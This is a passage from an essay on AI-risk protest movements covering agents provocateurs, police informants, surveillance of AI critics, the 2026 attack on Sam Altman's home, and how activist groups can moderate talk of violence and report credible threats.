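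The later leadership has continued to break the law peacefully and accept the punishment. A jury convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour charges for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in February 2025, though the judge dismissed one on free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence, starting on 14 August 2026, and expected to serve seven days. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter had gone to jail the previous December.

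The court also told Kaufmyn to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the organisers had already begun moving their demonstrations to City Hall because they wanted legislators to stop the companies. The move also takes the group's protests farther from the employees whose safety it had feared for.

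## Agents provocateurs, informants and other spoilers

Organisers can seldom tell whether a member who keeps arguing for violence is sincere or is working for the police, a company or a rival group. In the first major study of the problem, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1974, the sociologist Gary Marx examined 34 cases of agents who had joined movements, mostly American student, antiwar and Black groups of the previous decade. In about two-thirds of the cases, the agent seemed to have gone beyond collecting information and encouraged the group to act.

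### Who informs, and why some start to incite

Some of the agents Marx describes were police officers, but many were civilians. Some of these civilians opposed the group's politics or thought they were serving their country, while others wanted money or had quarrelled with fellow activists. Some had little choice, because the police had arrested them and offered to drop the charges.

Police still recruit people this way. In 2026 the FBI contacted dozens of people who had protested at Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, according to *FBI Tried to Flip Anti-ICE Protesters Into Informants* (Frances and Hurowitz, 2026). One of them, who had been arrested while playing the cello there, said, "They were asking me to inform."

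An informant may end up inciting people without planning to. A newcomer who only listens looks suspicious, so the informant volunteers for tasks and talks like a militant. Handlers want useful information, and routine meetings about leaflets provide little of it. An informant who expects activists to be violent may also speak to them as if they were, and some of them may respond.

*The Invisibilities of Social Control* (Deflem, 1992) summarises Marx's later work on how policing can produce the offences it is supposed to prevent. Heavy enforcement can unintentionally lead to more frequent or more serious offences, and an infiltrator can deliberately steer a group towards crimes.

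An informant can end up helping to carry out the plan he reported, as the Camden 28 case shows. In 1971 a group of mostly Catholic antiwar activists in Camden, New Jersey, planned to break into a draft board's office and destroy its files. Robert Hardy, a friend of some of them, disliked the plan and told the FBI. He then became one of the group's most useful members, supplying most of the tools, which the FBI paid for, and teaching the others how to use them. He later swore that the raid would not have happened without him. A jury acquitted all 17 people who stood trial in 1973, although they admitted the break-in.

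The trial established that an informant had supplied the means for a crime, but it did not show incitement to violence, since the activists never meant to hurt anyone. Other activists cannot count on such a verdict, and someone who agrees to an undercover officer's plan may well go to prison for it. American courts accept an entrapment defence only if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. In England entrapment is not a defence, though a judge can halt an unfair prosecution.

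Besides incitement, Marx (1979), in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, describes efforts to ruin a movement's public image, cut off its money, drive away its members and set its leaders against one another. An agent can do much of this without proposing a crime. Marx also warned against treating movements as helpless, because their fate depends on "a complex interplay" of external and internal causes.

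### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a series of secret programmes, known as COINTELPRO, to disrupt American political groups. The targets were the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black nationalists, and the student and antiwar New Left. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the programmes in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists their purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence and "maintaining the existing social and political order". The last purpose helps explain why the FBI classed Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence, as a Black nationalist target.

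The committee counted more than 2,000 approved actions, many of them anonymous letters or stories planted in the press. Some were meant to cause violence. In January 1969 FBI headquarters approved a letter telling the leader of a Chicago gang, the Blackstone Rangers, that the Black Panthers planned to kill him. The Chicago office had written that the letter might lead to reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. In San Diego, where the Panthers were fighting a rival Black organisation, agents reported shootings and beatings to headquarters and claimed part of the credit. The FBI's own files prove that officials tried to provoke violence between groups, here with forged letters rather than infiltrators urging protesters to riot.

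Informants were far more common than such operations. At the committee's hearings, its chief counsel called informants "absolutely essential" to the FBI's intelligence work. Government auditors had found informants in more than 80% of the domestic intelligence investigations they sampled.

Mary Jo Cook and Gary Thomas Rowe, both FBI informants, testified to the Church Committee. Cook had reported on a political group, Vietnam Veterans Against the War. Rowe had infiltrated the Ku Klux Klan. He said he had warned the bureau before Klansmen attacked the Freedom Riders in Birmingham in 1961, and had then taken part in the attack. His testimony was evidence that the FBI kept paying an informant who committed violence, but not that the attack was his idea.

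The FBI also spread false rumours that genuine activists were informants, a tactic known as putting a "snitch jacket" on someone. The committee thought this especially dangerous in groups that had killed suspected informers. Such suspicion could be deadly whether or not the FBI had planted it. In 1975 members of the American Indian Movement murdered Anna Mae Aquash, one of its leading women. Prosecutors said her killers believed she was an informant, and the FBI has said she was not. Juries convicted two men decades later, in 2004 and 2010.

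A rumour can also weaken a group without anyone being hurt. A 1970 FBI memo recommended more interviews with activists to increase their paranoia and convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Activists who constantly search for agents may be doing what the agency wanted.

### Britain's undercover police

London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit in 1968, later called the Special Demonstration Squad, whose officers lived as activists for years at a time. The Undercover Policing Inquiry is examining that unit and a later national one. Its *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) covers the squad's officers and managers from 1968 to 1982 and contains the inquiry's latest published findings.

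Its chairman, Sir John Mitting, concluded that the squad should have closed in the 1970s. According to Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means*, he judged only three of the more than 1,000 infiltrated groups to be legitimate targets. He accepted that the squad had helped police control demonstrations, but decided that this did not justify its methods. Officers had reported on lawful politics, entered people's homes under false names and, in some cases, deceived women into sexual relationships. These findings about surveillance and deceit are serious, but they do not establish that the squad had a policy of inciting violence.

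The inquiry has since heard claims that officers committed or incited crimes, according to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*. The best-known claim is about Bob Lambert, who posed as an animal rights activist called Bob Robinson in the 1980s. Activists say he planted an incendiary device in a Debenhams department store in 1987. Lambert denies it, and the inquiry has not published a finding.

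It may not do so for some time. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry*, by a law firm that represents more than a hundred participants, expects closing statements in February 2027 and another interim report later that year. Mitting will then retire. In July 2026 the Home Office began consulting on what to do with the remaining stages, which were meant to examine current law and recommend changes. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* treats the consultation as an attempt to end the inquiry early. The group campaigns for the people who were spied on, but the later stages did lack a chair.

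A British court has come closer to finding incitement. In 2009 police arrested 114 climate activists near Nottingham before some of them could occupy the Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station. The occupation was meant to be peaceful. An undercover officer, Mark Kennedy, had helped plan it and had secretly recorded a meeting. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed 20 convictions because prosecutors had not given the recordings to the defence. The court said that Kennedy had exceeded his authorisation and was "arguably, an agent provocateur", but it did not have to decide whether he had incited anybody.

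### Montebello and Denver

In August 2007 the leaders of Canada, the United States and Mexico met at Montebello, Quebec. At a protest outside, union president Dave Coles told three men in bandanas, one holding a rock, to leave. A video of this spread online. Three days later, Quebec's provincial police admitted that the men were its officers. *It's Official* (McGreal, 2007) quotes a CBC report that the force denied sending them to provoke the crowd, but McGreal thought the video proved otherwise.

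According to The Dominion, a Canadian newspaper, the officers belonged to a team whose official task was to blend into crowds, identify people committing crimes and stop them. Protesters complained to Quebec's police ethics authorities. Council of Canadians' *Quebec’s police ethics committee holds hearings into provocateurs at Montebello summit* reports that the authorities ordered hearings on whether the officers had incited others to violence, sworn at people and refused to identify themselves. A union press release, CNW's *Decision finds police at Montebello incited violence*, presented this order as a verdict, though it also says that the officers still had to appear before a committee. The complaint was later "mired in red tape", Coles said in NUPGE's *Court calls Montebello crackdown unconstitutional*.

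The police admitted the disguise, and the rock is visible in the video. Those facts justify suspicion, but they are not an official finding of incitement. Whatever he intends, a disguised officer who carries a rock may encourage others to pick one up.

The evidence from Denver in 2020 is more detailed because the FBI made recordings, which a source later gave to a journalist along with FBI documents. Michael "Mickey" Windecker joined the city's racial justice protests as a paid informant. The Intercept's *The FBI Paid a Violent Felon to Infiltrate Denver's Racial Justice Movement* reports that he encouraged violence, accused activist leaders of cooperating with the police and tried to draw protesters into stings. His accusations had the same effect as the old snitch jackets, whether or not anyone had told him to make them.

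Atlanta Black Star reports that the FBI allegedly paid him $20,000. He and an undercover agent drove the activist Bryce Shelby to the home of Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and tried to get Shelby to talk about assassinating Weiser. Shelby seemed interested on the recording but eventually decided against it.

These recordings are stronger evidence of incitement than anything public from Montebello, although no court or official inquiry appears to have ruled that Windecker incited violence. They don't show that he caused Denver's riots. The worst clashes came between 28 May and 5 June, just after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Transcend describes a recording of Windecker meeting his FBI handler on 28 August, twelve weeks after those clashes.

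### How common provocateurs are

Nobody knows how often agents incite movements to violence. *Notes On The Discovery, Collection, And Assessment Of Hidden And Dirty Data* (Marx, 1984) examines how hidden information becomes public, including through accidents, whistle-blowers and freedom of information laws. Most of the cases above became public by luck. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO by stealing files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971, Kennedy's girlfriend found a passport in his real name, and somebody happened to be filming at Montebello.

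Many agents must have escaped exposure, so the known cases are an undercount. They are also unrepresentative, because an informant who hands out explosives is likely to feature in a trial, while one who sits quietly through meetings for three years leaves little to discover. Marx's two-thirds therefore describes cases that had attracted attention, not the share of all informants who incite. The FBI had thousands of informants in the early 1970s.

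Movements also have a motive to exaggerate the role of provocateurs, because blaming them spares organisers from asking what went wrong with their own discipline. On 27 May 2020 a masked man with an umbrella smashed the windows of a car parts shop in Minneapolis. People online soon claimed he was an officer from neighbouring St Paul, but the officer's department said he had been elsewhere. A police investigator later linked the man to a white supremacist gang, but never proved it in court. Officials can be just as quick to blame outsiders. Minnesota's governor estimated that about 80 per cent of the rioters came from other states, but jail records showed that most of the people arrested lived in Minnesota.

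The historical record makes it reasonable to plan for provocateurs, in democracies as well as dictatorships, but it is almost no help in working out who threw a particular bottle. Good evidence for blaming an agent would be a police admission, a payment record, a recording or an identification that independent people have checked. Showing that the violence helped the authorities isn't enough, because sincere protesters often do things that help the authorities.

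Suspicious behaviour is also poor evidence that someone is an informant. Suppose a group of 200 people contains two informants, and that six in ten informants push for riskier tactics and avoid questions about their past, but so does one in 20 of the other members. On average, about one informant and ten ordinary members will fit that description. If the group expels them all, about nine in ten of those expelled will be innocent, and an informant may still remain.

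### Refusing the proposal, whoever makes it

*How Agent Provocateurs Harm Our Movements* (2021) is a guide from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC), which promotes the study of civil resistance. It covers both actual agents and people who behave like them, because both make a movement smaller and weaker. Organisers can therefore deal with the behaviour without establishing who employs the person.

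If a volunteer suggests setting fire to a company's delivery van, the others can respond without working out whether the volunteer is sincere, joking or an undercover officer. They refuse, tell the organisers and write down the exact words. If the volunteer is sincere, the refusal may prevent a fire. An undercover officer would have no conspiracy to prosecute, and the note would help the group show that it had refused. Someone who was joking learns that the group doesn't joke about arson. In all three cases, the organisers report the threat if it seems real.

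The refusal has to cover offers of help too. The Camden activists lacked tools and experience until Hardy supplied both. A group can require all equipment and payments to go through a named treasurer, and turn down anything its plans don't need, such as bolt cutters for a march. It should also be wary of secret meetings for the "serious" members, since flattery can easily separate a few people from those who would object.

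Limits on who can authorise an action give members another reason to refuse a proposal. If two named organisers must approve every action in writing, a persuasive person in a pub or a stranger with a megaphone cannot commit the group to anything. The approval should specify what people will do, where and until when. This is slower than letting anyone improvise, and participants who value independence may resent it. Local groups can choose their own two organisers, so that decisions don't all have to go to a national office.

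Steve Chase, who has written for the ICNC, thinks that activists who favour diversity of tactics have neglected this problem. He writes that he had never heard anyone who promoted violent tactics discuss agents provocateurs (Chase 2017). Promising to respect whatever other people choose to do gives an infiltrator cover. Many activists who make this promise do worry a great deal about police spies. They tend to rely on secrecy and small groups of friends, but Kennedy spent years inside circles like these.

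Members should also agree not to call anyone an informant in public or in group chats without evidence. A member who suspects someone can privately tell one or two trusted organisers, who consider what the suspect did. If the suspect broke the rule, the ordinary penalties apply. If not, the organisers can quietly limit the suspect's access to money and personal data, as they should for any newcomer, and tell the accuser to drop the subject.

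The ban shouldn't protect an agent the group has caught. Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (2021) describes a strike in which a man urged workers to answer violence with violence. The pacifist A. J. Muste investigated and discovered that someone was paying the man to do it. Muste exposed him, the workers stayed nonviolent, and they won. Muste knew about the payment before he spoke, whereas most accusers have no such evidence. The story comes from a movement that admires Muste, and nobody can know whether the workers would have turned violent if he had kept quiet.

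### What secrecy costs

An informant has little to report if the group publishes its plans. Gandhi wrote to the viceroy about his plans before the salt campaign of 1930. A group that holds lawful demonstrations can announce the time, place, route and rules, and hold most planning meetings in the open. It still has good reasons to keep members' home addresses, medical details and legal advice private.

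Groups that break the law peacefully find openness harder. An occupation of a power station, for example, depends on surprise, because the police will be waiting if the date is public. Such groups can at least publish their limits and keep secret only the few details that would let someone stop the action. An informant will probably learn those details anyway, so an open movement should avoid any plan that would be disastrous if the police knew about it.

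Secrecy also makes it harder to grow. A rule that two existing members must vouch for each newcomer would have excluded most of the people who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026, since few of them can have known anyone in it. The rule would also favour friends of existing members, who tend to resemble them. It might not even keep agents out, because a patient infiltrator can spend six months befriending two members. Genuine volunteers with little spare time will probably go elsewhere.

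Suspicion of infiltrators can directly cause violence. At Hong Kong's airport in August 2019, protesters tied up two men they suspected of working undercover for the mainland authorities. Their fear had some basis, since the Hong Kong police had admitted a day earlier to disguising officers as protesters.

### Fake accounts and AI-generated personas

An agent had to write each of the FBI's forged letters. In April 2025, 404 Media and WIRED reported that a company called Massive Blue was selling American police forces AI-generated personas that talk to suspects online. Its sample characters included a college protester and a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman with an interest in activism. Pinal County, Arizona, had signed a $360,000 contract, paid for with an anti-human-trafficking grant. The reporters found no arrests resulting from it. Their reporting shows that the company offered police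 a tool for befriending activists, but not that any persona incited a crime.

Researchers at the University of Zurich provided some evidence that such personas can pass as people. Over several months, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The personas included a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the comments were several times more persuasive than human ones. They had not asked users for consent, and after an outcry in April 2025 they decided not to publish. The forum's users agree to be open to persuasion, so the result may overstate what a bot could do in a hostile or close-knit group.

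Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports that Anthropic described several cases in which state surveillance operations had used its model. Once software can read every public channel, a small agency can monitor many more groups than its officers could infiltrate.

An organiser now has to consider that a new member of a chat server might be an undercover officer, a company's contractor, a bored teenager or a program. The rule about proposals works for all of them. A moderator removes a message that urges violence, saves a copy and reports any real threat, without first deciding whether a human wrote it. Asking every awkward newcomer to prove they are human would mostly drive away real people.

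Impersonation of known people requires further precautions. An account with the name and photograph of PauseAI's chief executive might tell volunteers to gather outside a researcher's home that night, or a recording might circulate in which a familiar voice says that breaking windows is now allowed. A group can prepare by listing its official accounts on its website and stating there that only events on its public calendar are real. Local organisers should telephone a known number before acting on any unusual instruction. If a fake appears, the group can post a short denial on its official accounts within the hour, repeat the rule and keep the original file for investigators.

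### Surveillance of AI critics

American police have begun to treat hostility to AI as a possible sign of extremism. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal agencies and from fusion centres, where American police forces share intelligence. A New York police report uses the term "anti-tech violent extremism" and predicts that AI could fuel large protests that turn into unrest. It also warns that "paranoid views regarding AI" may spread after the trial of members of the Zizians, a small group obsessed with AI's dangers. Three members face murder charges. WIRED notes that a milder version of the group's fears is common among AI researchers and AI companies.

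*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin from a Philadelphia fusion centre. The bulletin listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected protest and speech, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Its examples included someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the novel *Dune*. The centre admitted that it knew of no specific plan to attack a data centre in the area.

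Police have reason to look for threats after somebody tried to firebomb an AI executive's home, but the bulletin's indicators describe thousands of harmless people. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* adds that police have reportedly arrested people at public meetings about data centres in California, New Jersey and elsewhere. Most of this evidence concerns opponents of data centres, who may know nothing about PauseAI or Stop AI.

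Companies monitor protesters too. Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, relies on job advertisements and interviews with Anthropic's security staff. One manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection firm, had given Anthropic an hour's warning that a protest would start early, so its executives could avoid it. Boguslaw also reports that the company tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime has occurred. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Tracking the time of a public protest is ordinary security work, and much less intrusive than joining the group that organised it. Boguslaw presents no evidence that Anthropic placed anyone inside a protest group.

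*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes an effort to have the United States government classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The classification would make it easier for companies and federal police to exchange information about citizens. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be more surveillance of critics. Supporters argue, correctly, that other critical sectors now depend on AI.

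Legal pressure has come from both companies and the government. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had used its court battle with Elon Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that OpenAI had also demanded its messages about a California AI safety bill. A group has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand even if it has nothing to hide.

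In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no protest, but Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads it as aimed at AI's opponents because President Trump had just blamed opposition to AI on China. American law on foreign agents has generally covered only people who act at a foreign power's request or direction, so merely wanting a treaty with China should not count. Groups that receive money or advice from abroad would still be wise to keep good records and ask a lawyer.

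There appears to be no published evidence that the police, an intelligence agency or a company has incited an AI risk group to violence. This is weak reassurance, because the British and American cases often took years to emerge and the AI groups are young. But organisers who blamed an attack on a provocateur today would have nothing to support the claim, and would look as if they were avoiding responsibility for their own supporters.

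Organisers can prepare members for contact with the police. In the United States, people can decline to answer an FBI agent's questions and ask for a lawyer, but lying to the agent is a crime. If the police ask a member to inform, the member should tell a lawyer first, then the organisers if the lawyer agrees. The group should be equally clear that warning the police about a threat to someone's life is not informing on the movement. Otherwise, a member who hears a friend describe plans for an attack may keep quiet for fear of being called a snitch.

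## People who attack alone: prevention and response

A member can report a friend's plan only if the friend mentions it, and people who attack alone may barely know anyone in the movement whose cause they adopt. The man charged with attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had posted in the online spaces of two AI groups. Both groups say he had no other involvement with them.

### The attack on Altman's home

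*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. The top of a driveway gate caught fire. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with fuel and more incendiary devices. Nobody reported any injuries.

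Police also found a document he had apparently written. Its author said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, discussed "our impending extinction" by AI, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that the man travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. He is charged federally with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under American law can mean an incendiary device. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News'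 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May.

The prosecution and defense disagree about his state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and described a man diligently carrying out what he believed was his mission. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters he had a history of autism and mental illness. By July, Ward was saying the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person in a mental health crisis can also have a political motive.

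ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), published on 8 July, appears to be the latest detailed report on the case. The court heard that the defendant's diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show enough evidence for a trial. The outcome of that hearing is unclear, and no verdict is known.

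Even the description "lone attacker" is provisional. In June, police were considering whether he had coordinated with someone, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. That call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and none of these reports mentions charges against anyone else.

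### What activists had seen

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. He had no role in PauseAI and didn't take part in its campaigns or attend its events.

On 3 December 2025, he posted: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Goldman quotes this post, but it is not clear whether it led to the warning. He was still posting on the server in the weeks before the attack.

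His contact with Stop AI was briefer. According to the group, he introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack, asked about violence, and stopped posting after it gave him a firm answer.

He was more explicit in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI. According to Duffy, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare. He also wrote, according to reporters, a blog predicting that AI would cause human extinction.

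Together these fragments look alarming, but nobody is known to have seen them all. PauseAI's moderators had an ambiguous message, Stop AI's had a question, and the podcast's hosts had a remark that could have been a tasteless joke. If the groups had shared this information, they might have taken him more seriously. But a shared file on every awkward newcomer would be a private surveillance system, full of rumours and attractive to anyone who wanted to harm activists. A narrower arrangement is easier to defend. Each group could name one safety contact, and the contacts could share the exact words of specific statements about violence, but nothing about the person's opinions.

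### Three other incidents

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over what they called a possible shooting from a car near Altman's home. They seized three firearms, according to Gizmodo's *Home of OpenAI CEO allegedly attacked for a second time*. The police press release mentioned neither Altman nor a motive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026). *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats the two incidents as part of an escalating pattern, but says it is unclear whether the suspects were targeting Altman.

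Earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "no data centers". Gibson had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data center.

On 15 September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) reports that the vandalism happened at the start of an AI summit in the city. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby, and that one slogan read "burn the data centers". The reported damage was to windows and walls, although that headline says "ransack". Police questioned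 a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

| Incident in 2026 | People involved | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's home and OpenAI's office, 10 April | One man charged | A document about extinction from AI, not yet tested at trial |
| Near Altman's home, 12 April | Two people arrested | None made public |
| Councilman's home, April | Unknown | A note opposing data centres |
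| Mila and a nearby building, 15 September | About ten | Graffiti against data centres |

Only the firebombing has a documented connection to the fear that AI will end humanity. The councilman's attacker may have cared about noise, water or land and had no view on superintelligence. The Montreal vandals acted as a group, so measures against isolated attackers would hardly apply to them. In *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, Axios judged in April that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence, and one more case of vandalism since then does not establish one. Still, the incidents give AI executives, researchers and local politicians reason to be afraid.

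### What attackers tell other people

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. It relies on what that person says and does, because personality and background predict violence poorly. Many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand to someone other than the target, which researchers call leakage.

The most relevant study for attacks on executives is a US Secret Service project on assassination, which Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published in 1999. It covered 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had threatened the target directly or told the police, so waiting for a direct threat would miss most attackers. But about two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack.

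Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found a similar pattern in *Bombing Alone* (2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told friends or family that they intended to take part in terrorism. About a third had a history of mental illness. Many of these attackers carried out the violence alone but had people around them who could have spoken up.

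These studies work backwards from attackers and leave out people who said similar things but never attacked anyone, which makes the warnings seem more useful than they were at the time. The researchers also relied heavily on public records, and reporters look much harder for warning signs after an attack.

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues tried to make such signs more specific in a 2012 typology of warning behaviours. One is "last resort" language, in which a person declares that violence is now the only option and that time has run out. The December message on PauseAI's server was urgent but did not mention violence, and activists write with similar urgency about petitions. A moderator who saw the message could reasonably have asked what he meant, but would have had little basis for calling the police.

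People who notice a warning often keep it to themselves. In a study of American school attacks, the Secret Service and the Department of Education found that someone else had known of the attacker's idea or plan in 81 per cent of incidents, and most of those who knew were other young people. In follow-up interviews with a small number of these bystanders, some said they had not believed the threat, and others said they had expected adults to react badly.

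Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans (2016) found that friends may be the best placed to notice early signs of violent extremism, but that fear of damaging the friendship makes them less willing to raise their concerns. In British research, Paul Thomas and colleagues (2017) found that people saw reporting as a way to protect someone they cared about, but worried about what would happen to that person afterwards. Many wanted to speak to somebody face to face.

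A movement can make these conversations easier by giving members a named person to call and explaining what that person will do. The contact might help a worried friend decide whether the remark was a threat or a sign of distress, and whether a relative or doctor could help. The contact has to say at the outset that they will report a credible danger to life to the police, because members who learn this only after confiding in someone are unlikely to confide again.

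### Screening 100,000 members

Searching the whole membership for dangerous people, perhaps with software that reads every post, would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose one of a movement's 100,000 members will attack somebody, and a screen catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. That screen is far more accurate than any known method of predicting such a rare act, but it would still flag about 1,000 harmless members.

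The screen wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,999 harmless members, or about 1,000 people. It has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the attacker too. Anyone flagged therefore has about a one in 1,100 chance of being dangerous, and there is a one in ten chance that the screen misses the attacker.

A second review helps. Suppose trained reviewers examine everyone on the list, clear 95 per cent of the harmless people and keep a dangerous one 90 per cent of the time. About 50 harmless people remain, and the chance that the attacker is still on the list is 81 per cent. A third approach is to ignore general signs and respond only to threats that mention a target and a plan. Suppose half of all attackers make such a threat where moderators can see it, and only one harmless member in 100,000 does.

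| Method | Harmless people flagged | Chance of catching the attacker | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | About 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Broad screen, then review | About 50 | 81% | 1 in 63 |
| Specific threats only | About 1 | 50% | 1 in 3 |

The figures are invented, but any screen for something so rare has the same problem. Expelling everyone on the first list would be unfair to about 1,000 people, and reporting them all would make a serious warning hard to pick out from the worthless ones. But a one in three chance of an attack easily justifies a call to the police.

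### Moderating in proportion

Moderators can respond to weak signs with steps that are easy to take and reverse, and keep severe measures for specific signs. If a message is ambiguous, a moderator should personally ask the sender in private, "What did you have in mind?" Most people will explain that they meant a protest. Somebody who sounds desperate may need a longer conversation, a crisis line or a relative's help. Moderators are not clinicians and should not try to diagnose anyone.

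A post that praises or encourages violence breaks the group's rule, so moderators remove it and restrict the account. If a message mentions an intended victim, a weapon, a date or travel, moderators save it and call the police immediately.

PauseAI's warning was proportionate by this standard. A message with no explicit call to violence does not justify expulsion, and the warning shows someone was reading the channel. But a warning only tells people what not to post. Asking the man a question might have revealed more about his state of mind, though he could have lied or ignored it.

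Stop AI's answer also stated its rule correctly, but when someone asks permission to talk about violence, a moderator has an obvious chance to ask why. "Yes, it will. Why do you ask?" would have upheld the rule and kept him talking. A volunteer could also have messaged him privately when he went quiet. Nobody can know whether this would have helped. A forum with few volunteers cannot follow up with every newcomer who leaves, but it could do so with the few who raise violence themselves.

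Before banning someone who has talked about violence, moderators should copy the messages, record the reason for the ban, and decide whether anyone outside the group needs to know.

### The dispute over extinction warnings

Some critics think moderation comes too late because the danger comes from the movement's message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic language could radicalise "young, anxious followers" even without any call for violence. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had never advocated violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences.

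Most people accept that force can be justified to stop someone from killing. If AI executives are about to kill everyone, an attack on one of them may look like the defence of billions of people. A speaker who explicitly rejects violence may still have supplied the rest of this argument, and a frightened listener can add the premise that violence is justified in this case.

Advocates reply that a true warning is not incitement. Someone who warns that a dam may burst has not told anyone to attack its engineers. American law similarly protects even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. AI's own creators also describe it in existential terms, as Axios points out. If speaking of extinction makes a person responsible for violence, some heads of AI companies share that responsibility.

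But this reply shows only that people are entitled to give such warnings. A warning can be true and lawful and still slightly increase the risk of an attack. If the danger from AI is real, silence also does harm, possibly far more. Critics who think the danger is imaginary see little harm in toning the warnings down, so much of the dispute is about whether AI is dangerous.

Another reply is that violence would not stop AI. If OpenAI lost its chief executive, it would appoint another, and its competitors in the United States and China would carry on. An attack would also give governments reasons to protect the companies and watch their critics. If violence would not stop AI, the self-defence argument fails, because force that cannot prevent a death is not a defence against it. This reply is strong, but a group that relies on it alone invites people to look for a target whose loss would matter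 more. The group also needs to say that killing people is wrong whether or not it would work.

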